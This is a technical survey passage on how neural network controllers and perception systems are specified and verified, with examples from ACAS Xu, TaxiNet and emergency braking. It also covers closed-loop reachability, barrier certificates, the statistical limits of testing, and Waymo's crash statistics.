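Researchers have tried to adapt test coverage to neural networks, for example by counting the units that a set of tests activates. Bensalem and colleagues object that a unit, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so the score may be unrelated to the property that matters. Random static might activate many units without testing how the network handles pedestrians. Even with a perfect coverage measure, someone would still have to decide whether each output was correct.

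Labelled test images do provide right answers, though only for those images. They let engineers estimate how often the network is wrong, which Bensalem and colleagues define as

> the sum, over all inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), of the probability that *x* occurs in use.

Estimating the error rate requires *g* only for the images in the sample, which people can label. A low estimate is evidence of a low error rate, but it does not prove that the output is correct for every input.

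### Comparison with a trusted reference

If nobody can write *g* down, engineers can compare the network with something they already trust. For example, Alberti and colleagues give a specification for two networks that each take five inputs between 0 and 1. The networks' first outputs must differ by at most 0.125 for every combination of inputs. A proof covers all of these combinations without sample images or labels.

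Proving that a new network is equivalent to a reference does not show that the reference is correct. If the older network fails to detect cyclists at night, an equivalent new network will too. A lookup table is a better reference when engineers have calculated and checked its entries, but it lists outputs only at chosen points, so they must also decide what is correct between those points.

Tolerances also add up. If engineers replace a network four times, and each version is within 0.125 of the one before, the last may differ from the first by as much as 0.5. Even a small difference in scores can change a classifier's label when the top two scores are close. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish equivalence of the output values from equivalence of the predicted class.

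Comparing a new network with the old one works best when the change is not supposed to alter behaviour, for example when engineers store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. It is less useful when they retrain a network to correct its mistakes, because the new network should then behave differently.

### Properties that link several inputs

People often know how two answers should be related even when they do not know either answer. Consider a network that sets a car's braking force from its speed *v* and the distance *d* to an obstacle. An engineer may not know the ideal force for every situation, but can still require that

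> if *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂, then *f*(*d*₁, *v*) ≥ *f*(*d*₂, *v*).

Monotonicity means, for example, that at the same speed a car must brake at least as hard for a nearer obstacle as for a farther one. Symmetry means that a mirror-image situation should get a mirror-image response. Global robustness requires any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, to produce similar outputs. *Reluplex* already defined it in terms of small differences in scores, which avoids the impossibility result for labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses global robustness as its main example of a property that links several runs of a network.

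Until recently, the tools' common query language, VNN-LIB, could not express such properties directly, because version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into a larger one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the merged network is not the one that runs in the vehicle, and that the verifier cannot reuse results about one copy for the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and specify that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights.

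The new version was adopted quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every regular benchmark in the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The extended track also included 50 instances that, judging by their name, test monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks. Verifiers can therefore work on properties that Alberti and colleagues said in 2025 even the winning tools could not handle.

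These properties still allow a lot of bad behaviour. A network that never brakes satisfies the monotonicity requirement, because its braking force is always zero. Requiring several properties together rules out more bad behaviour.

The collision-avoidance networks choose among a strong or weak turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one of the software designers' requirements, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. No network that always gives the same advice can satisfy both this requirement and a symmetry test. For example, a network that always advises a strong left turn meets the requirement but fails the symmetry test, while one that always advises "clear of conflict" does the reverse.

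No other network can meet both requirements either. An exactly head-on encounter is its own mirror image, so symmetry requires advice that is also its own mirror image. Only "clear of conflict" qualifies, and the designers' requirement rules it out, so somebody has to add an exception for head-on encounters. A network that always turned towards the other aircraft could still meet both requirements. Each added requirement narrows the range of acceptable networks, but engineers have no general way to tell when they have written enough requirements.

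### Objects instead of pixels

People usually state requirements in terms of objects. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The network might then be required to report a pedestrian whenever one is within 30 metres and in the car's path. This requirement is much closer to functional correctness than a limit on pixel changes.

A verifier works with lists of numbers, so somebody has to define how those numbers relate to real objects. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap. They describe a proof in three parts. A verifier first proves a property of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Engineers then prove that this implies a property of the real objects, given how the software converts objects into numbers. Finally, they prove that the property of the objects is enough for the whole program to meet its requirement.

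The conversion can cause trouble even in simple cases. Suppose a network receives "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. Listing the two values separately slows verification, and the slowdown grows steeply with more options. Engineers therefore often let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no". Vehicle, a specification language, lets users state the conversion as part of the specification. It translates the requirement into queries for a verifier and passes the results to Agda, which checks mathematical proofs.

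For a distance sensor, the conversion may be as simple as dividing by the maximum range. For a camera, it has to describe how a street scene becomes an image, including the effects of light, weather and people's clothes. Nobody has an exact formula for that, although a trained image generator can approximate it. A better specification language lets engineers state the right requirement, but they still need a model of the camera to prove that the system meets it.

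One of the competition's benchmarks takes a modest step in this direction. It uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. As Ladner and colleagues describe the requirement, at least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. Although this property is about an object, it still covers only small pixel changes to one sample image.

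### Specifications that are themselves learned

If people cannot write a rule for what a pedestrian or a car looks like, perhaps a network can learn one. Several benchmarks already rely on this idea.

One of them joins two networks. The first receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. The second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. If the first network draws every vehicle 2 metres too far away and the second underestimates every distance by 2 metres, the errors cancel and the proof succeeds even though both networks are wrong.

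Another benchmark tests whether a digit classifier handles slanted handwriting. A trained generator produces the slanted digits, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. A proof does not cover kinds of slant that the generator never learned to produce.

The sentence benchmark also depends on learned components. A language model produced some of the rewordings, and another network turned all the sentences into points. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains the points for one sentence and its variants. Whether these variants mean the same thing depends on how well the language model reworded the sentence. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence.

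In all three cases, the learned specification itself needs to be verified. If this is done with another learned specification, that one needs to be verified too. People can inspect a sample of the generated images or sentences, which gives statistical evidence, but the final guarantee then depends on that sample, however rigorous the proof about the network being verified. The result on ideal distances suggests that this problem is hard to avoid, because a learned specification that was always right about images would itself be a perfect classifier.

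An imperfect learned specification can still be useful. It can be larger and slower than the network in the vehicle, which may make it more accurate. If it makes different errors, it may expose faults in the smaller network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) suggests inferring a "likely specification" from a system's behaviour and using it to test the learned component. A mistake in the specification leads to a false alarm or a missed fault in testing, but in a proof it can make the guarantee false for inputs that nobody will ever inspect.

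### Can engineers specify the whole system instead?

Seshia and colleagues also argue that specifying a learned component formally "may be unnecessary" if engineers specify the behaviour of the whole system, or of a part of it that they can describe precisely. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. The requirement involves only positions and distances, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. It also separates harmful errors from harmless ones. Mistaking a van for a lorry doesn't matter if the car keeps its distance from both, but failing to notice the van does.

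This is a good answer for tasks where perception serves a physical goal, but it has two limits. First, a car that never leaves its parking space also meets the requirement. Minimum distance is a safety property, and functional correctness would at least require the car to reach its destination too. Second, the proof needs a model of the car's surroundings, and Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables such a model needs. The model also has to describe what a pedestrian looks like to the camera, which the requirement itself had avoided.

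Leahy and colleagues see requirements as a research problem in their own right. They call for research on how to verify that engineers have correctly and completely translated a system-level requirement into requirements for each component. For example, if a car must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways, engineers have to work out what that requires of the sensors, the decision logic and the brakes.

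It is also hard to specify reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer possible. If a car's brakes weaken, a monitor can detect the change, but it is unclear whether the car should then brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether. People expect a human driver to do something reasonable, and Leahy and colleagues note that this expectation is very difficult to turn into requirements.

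How much system-level specification helps therefore depends on the task. For emergency braking, engineers can state most of what they want in metres and seconds. For an underwater vehicle that searches for mines, the requirement is clear, because each object either is or is not a mine, but almost everything depends on how mines appear to the sensors. For a drone that reports suspicious boats in a harbour, even the requirement is missing. Two experienced officers may disagree about the same boat, and a verifier has nothing to check until somebody decides what counts as suspicious.

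## Does it help to verify the network together with its vehicle and surroundings?

It helps when people can describe success by where the vehicle goes. This approach, called closed-loop verification, verifies the network together with models of the vehicle it steers and of the surroundings. In the loop, the network receives an observation and issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the network receives a new observation. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) explain that a specification for a network alone usually restricts its outputs, while one for the closed loop usually restricts the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed.

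If the network is verified together with its vehicle and surroundings, nobody has to define a centre line in pixels for an aircraft that taxies by camera. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) require the whole system to keep the aircraft within *d* metres of the centre line at all times.

The requirement can also include the task. A reach-avoid specification demands that

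> from every allowed starting state, the vehicle reaches its goal at some step and never enters an unsafe state.

This rules out the car that never leaves its parking space, because it never arrives.

### Why accuracy on single frames settles little

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute, so a network that is right 99% of the time gets about 18 wrong each minute. Scattered errors may do no harm, because the vehicle barely moves before the next frame corrects the command. But if all 18 come in a row, a car at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres on false information. Errors are likely to cluster, since consecutive frames show almost the same scene and whatever caused one error is probably still in view.

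Robustness proofs for single images also do not address what a controller does over many steps, as Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They searched instead for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a taxiing aircraft fail, and the sequences they found were more likely than those found by the baseline methods.

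### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every state that a vehicle could be in after each step. Suppose a vehicle has to stay within 10 metres of a line. Once a second, a network receives the vehicle's offset *p* from the line and shifts the vehicle sideways by *u*. Suppose also that the network has learned to halve the offset, so *u* = −*p*/2. The analysis proceeds as follows:

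1. The user enters the set of starting states, here all offsets between −1 and 1 metre.
2. A neural network verifier bounds the output, and finds that *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. The motion model, which here is just *p* + *u*, gives the next set of offsets, from −1.5 to 1.5.
4. The analysis repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new set.

Every second, the vehicle gets closer to the line, but the computed set grows by half. After six seconds the set extends to 11.4 metres, beyond the limit, although the true offset is at most 1.6 centimetres. The analysis is sound, because the computed set contains every state the vehicle can reach, but its result is inconclusive. As in interval arithmetic, the cause is that *p* and *u* are bounded separately. The analysis therefore includes cases where a vehicle on the far right steers further right, which this network never does. Each step then starts from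 the previous step's exaggerated set.

Splitting the starting set into strips 0.1 metres wide reduces the error, lowering the bound after one second from 1.5 to 0.55 metres. But using 20 strips per variable produces 64 million cells for six variables and about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for twelve. Symbolic analysis keeps the relation between *p* and *u*, so it finds that the next offset is *p*/2. However, it has to handle several steps as one large problem, which takes a lot of computation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore uses separate boxes for each step by default, and switches to symbolic analysis at the steps where the boxes are too large to prove the property.

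### Certificates

Engineers can sometimes avoid following the vehicle through time. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe barrier certificates, which assign a number to every state. A certificate proves safety if, for some chosen level,

- every starting state has a value at or below the level,
- every unsafe state has a value above it, and
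- the value never increases from one step to the next.

In the example, the distance from the line, |*p*|, is a valid certificate with a level of 1. All starting offsets are within 1 metre, all unsafe ones are beyond 10, and halving an offset never increases it. The vehicle therefore stays safe forever, and proving this requires checking only one step.

A Lyapunov function is a similar tool for proving stability, meaning that the system settles at a target. Its value must fall at every step until the system reaches the target. The distance |*p*| halves every second, so it also serves as a Lyapunov function and proves that the vehicle approaches the line.

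The conditions that a certificate function must meet concern one step, so ordinary neural network verifiers can check them for learned controllers, as in the drone stability and safety certificate benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2026. Finding a suitable function is harder. Samari and colleagues note that failing to find a valid certificate supports no conclusion about safety.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

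The collision-avoidance networks discussed throughout this report come from ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of scores for five advisories in each of 120 million situations, defined by seven variables that include the distance to the other aircraft, the speeds of both and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up over 2 gigabytes even after the designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers needed a table smaller than about 120 megabytes.

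Julian and colleagues trained a network that reproduced the scores in 2.4 megabytes. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, it matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because two advisories often have almost equal scores and a small error can swap their order. Penalizing errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures, partly because it smoothed out jumps between the table's entries.

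The version of ACAS Xu that became a standard benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The properties in *Reluplex*, such as the required turn in a head-on encounter, concern single decisions. A network can satisfy them even if the turn is not sharp enough or the system reverses it a second later.

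In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop safety for networks inspired by the ACAS X family, assuming limits on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

### How Bak and Tran found collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the full set of 45 networks safe at all the speeds its designers had trained it for. To make this easier, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carrying the system follows every advisory immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

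Bak and Tran also modified the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before it runs a network. A computer can then run the network on each rounded state instead of reasoning about its weights. Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into blocks. With 4 blocks for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether vertical separation is changing, there are 1,267,200.
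2. For each block, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep those for which the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the block safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so an encounter could begin there and end in a collision.

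The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system's aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, but the system turned it back. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder had passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input.

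Bak and Tran did prove a restricted version of the rounded system safe, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million blocks. It is weaker than the counterexamples because it applies to the original networks only if the aircraft's software also rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

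Random simulation rarely finds such collisions. Batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch. None of the 150 million equal-altitude simulations produced a collision in which the system's aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

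Another approach first works out which advisories are safe in each situation, then uses a verifier to check single decisions against that list. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* and found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks trained on a made-up policy. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof of which vertical manoeuvres are safe, and describes a network that advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then unsafely advised a descent at the same rate.

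### Is the table itself correct?

The original reason for using networks has since weakened. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) reduced each of five tables from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisories. They used a diagram of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated branches only once. The diagram keeps the chosen advisory but not the scores, so it can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft.

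Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks' outputs matched the tables in 92–99% of situations where the correct entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it was a turn. Part of this disagreement may arise because the networks were trained on a different version of the tables, since each of these five tables covers nearly 90 million situations, while the 2018 table had 120 million in total.

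Four of the ten properties from *Reluplex* fail on at least one of the five tables. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier proofs, since *Reluplex* had checked most of the properties on only a few networks. But it leaves engineers with two conflicting specifications of correct behaviour, the tables and the written properties. A closed-loop analysis can help to resolve such a conflict because it tests both against a requirement people agree on, that the aircraft must not collide.

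### TaxiNet: putting a camera in the loop

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles as numbers. A network that steers by camera receives an image, so researchers have to replace the camera with something a verifier can handle.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified TaxiNet, a network that helps to keep a Cessna on a runway, together with its aircraft and surroundings. The network takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error *θ*. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*. The motion model uses a constant taxiing speed of 5 metres per second and updates the aircraft's position and heading from the steering angle.

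The researchers replaced the camera with an image generator trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are *p*, *θ* and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to TaxiNet gives a combined network with 4 inputs instead of 128.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the motion model to find the cells the aircraft might enter next. Any cell from which the aircraft might eventually leave the runway counted as possibly unsafe. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds. Because getting close to the centre is part of the aircraft's task, this proof goes further than most towards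 functional correctness.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the real camera produces. Katz, Corso and colleagues tested this by searching for the generator image closest to each training image. Small distances are encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover a real image that differs even slightly from every generated one. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

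### Replacing the camera with an error model

Mitra and colleagues describe a method in which engineers replace the images with an error model, a record of how often the network gives each answer for each true position. When the aircraft is left of the line, for instance, the network might place it on the left 96 times in 100, in the centre 3 times and on the right once. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these rates with the motion model to compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

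How far engineers can trust this result depends on how many test images they used and how well those images represent the conditions of use. In its basic form, the method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's current state. Suppose three wrong frames in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway, and 1% of frames are wrong. The model then gives a probability of one in a million that any given three consecutive frames are all wrong. If a skid mark causes the errors and stays in view for all three frames, the true probability could be close to one in a hundred.

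A perception contract limits the network's error, for example by requiring that its estimate of the aircraft's position always be within 1 metre of the truth. Engineers prove that the aircraft is safe with any network that meets the contract, and then use data to check whether theirs does. A neural network verifier cannot perform this check, because the contract refers to the true position, which is not among the network's inputs.

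Leahy and colleagues call for ways to derive component requirements from system requirements, and contracts partly meet that need. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool that takes a requirement on the aircraft and computes the weakest condition on the network's estimates that guarantees it. Developers can then train and test the network against that condition, which may be much easier to meet than a requirement to be accurate in every frame because it allows every error that does not endanger the aircraft.

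### Results in 2025 and 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural networks that control physical systems, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. The category's 2025 benchmarks contain 12 problems, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The networks receive the exact state rather than camera images. In September 2026, the tool from *Closing the Loop* handled 10 of the 12 problems in a discrete-time version, compared with 8 for the next best tool, CORA.

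For four of those ten, the specification is false, and the tool only computed the reachable states. It proved the specification for the other six, the largest of which have six state variables. No tool in the comparison could handle a 12-variable quadrotor or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

The newest results with a camera are on emergency braking. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a network estimates the distance to it 20 times a second from 32 × 32 pixel images. The analysis covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and divides this range into 10,000 cells.

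| Images | Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | New method (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New method (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions are weak evidence about the network. The car in this benchmark can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In nearly a third of the starting states, the obstacle is too close for any controller to avoid.

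The method works better on networks that are easy to analyse. The colour result uses a simpler distance estimator than the one in the original benchmark. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simple estimator but only 10 with the original, whose distance errors are less than half as large. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that can be proved safe.

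The braking requirement also doesn't fully capture functional correctness. Every encounter in the model has an obstacle ahead, so a car that brakes as hard as possible in every frame would do as well as any other, even though drivers would find it useless. A fuller specification would add encounters with a clear road and require the car to keep moving in them. The image generator would then have to produce images of clear roads too.

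For an underwater vehicle that searches for mines, including the vehicle's motion in the verification helps little. A closed-loop proof could show that the vehicle covers its whole search area without hitting anything, but not that it recognises the mines.

### When conditions leave the model

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work, such as daylight, a dry runway and light wind. Closed-loop proofs have the form "if the model holds, the aircraft stays on the runway". Such a proof gives no information about what happens outside the model, so an aircraft verified only for daylight may or may not stay on the runway at dusk.

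Conditions can be inside the operational design domain but outside the image model. For example, the domain "runways in daylight" includes thousands of places that look different from the 200 metres on which TaxiNet's image generator was trained. The generator's two extra numbers have no fixed physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting the proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues built their colour image model around physical quantities, so users can enter a range for each condition and compare it with the stated domain. They caution that their images come from a simulator and that no formal guarantee connects the image model to a real camera.

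Verification can also help set the operating domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and tries to find a perception contract that fits the data and keeps the vehicle safe. If it fails, it narrows the range and tries again. Researchers have used it to find the sun angles and light levels at which an automated landing system is safe, according to the model.

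The motion model can also be wrong. Samari and colleagues write that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable, and existing ones tend to be either too simple and therefore incomplete, or too complicated to use. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed the hardware's limits.

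An underwater vehicle from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme follows pipes on the seabed, where currents that nobody knows in advance disturb its motion. Researchers verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar images. To account for the uncertain surroundings, they also ran reachability analysis while the vehicle was operating. This makes the proof depend less on what engineers assumed before launch, but the vehicle then needs sensors and monitors that can detect when an assumption has failed.

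## How much certainty can testing give?

Testing needs no model of the vehicle or its surroundings, because the real system runs in the real world. Engineers can also judge whether the system works correctly without a written definition of correct behavior. In a test of mine detection, for example, nobody has to specify what a mine looks like on sonar if the testers laid the mines and know where they are. But a test covers only the cases that come up, so a run of successes shows at most that failures are rare.

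### The 3/*p* rule

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

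The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | about 3,000 trials |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million hours (about 340 years) |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the system meets its target, which also depends on how likely the system was to meet it before testing. If one failure occurs during the test, the testers need about 4.7/*p* trials in total for the same confidence, and if two occur, they need about 6.3/*p*.

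The rule rests on four assumptions, all of which are hard to meet with learned components. The trials must be independent, but a thousand video frames of one street in the same rain are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The test conditions must match those in which the system will be used. The system must stay the same, so strictly speaking the count restarts after every software update. The testers must also recognise every failure, so they need an oracle for each trial.

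### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers often quote a target of one failure in a billion hours for catastrophic failures of civil airliners, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend it as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate gives each critical system about a one in ten chance of causing a single such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

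In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail in one of every billion ten-hour missions (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

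Butler and Finelli then examined ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

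Faster testing helps in some cases. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, reaching Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. A flight control system, however, receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing. The test must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing the output.

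Redundancy also improves reliability less than it would if failures were independent. Two programs that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs would then both fail on only one in a million. But when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the gain was much smaller, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Two networks trained on the same images probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

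In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question after faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the oracle were trustworthy. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from the earlier paper, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for, and testing can be enough for modest reliability targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

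### How many miles does a driverless car need?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to cars. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

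Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% lower injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

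The robotaxi company Waymo has since accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. By December 2025, after about 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. It was then driving over 4 million miles a week, about ten times as many as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo published.

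| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider. An independent study also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

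This is strong evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence is weaker for individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it lists as a 100% reduction. By the 3/*p* rule, that only rules out rates above 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. It is also unclear whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because the published category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the human rate.

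Making the comparison fair is also hard. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and the any-injury figure for crashes that people never report. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure. The airbag figures depend much less on how many people are in the car, and they show a similar reduction.

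The assumptions failed in November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway and, in a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The human benchmarks leave out freeways, so the favourable statistics did not cover these conditions. Waymo had also made corrections after similar incidents in May, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on earlier versions.

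Fleet statistics measure safety much better than they measure functional correctness. According to Waymo, none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not raise the crash rate, even though a car that drives into a closed road is not working correctly.

### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, most random tests cover easy cases. Adaptive stress testing, which Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer used on the taxiing aircraft described earlier, searches for the hard ones. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts and sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a failure, minus a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Three gusts with a one-in-ten chance each are together more likely than a single gust with a one-in-10,000 chance, so if both lead to a crash, the three gusts earn the higher reward.

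NASA's version is called AdaStress. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* describes it as a tool for systems that are too complex to verify formally and have too many possible inputs for random testing. AdaStress can treat a large neural network as a black box, needs few samples, and found previously unknown failure conditions in a case study.

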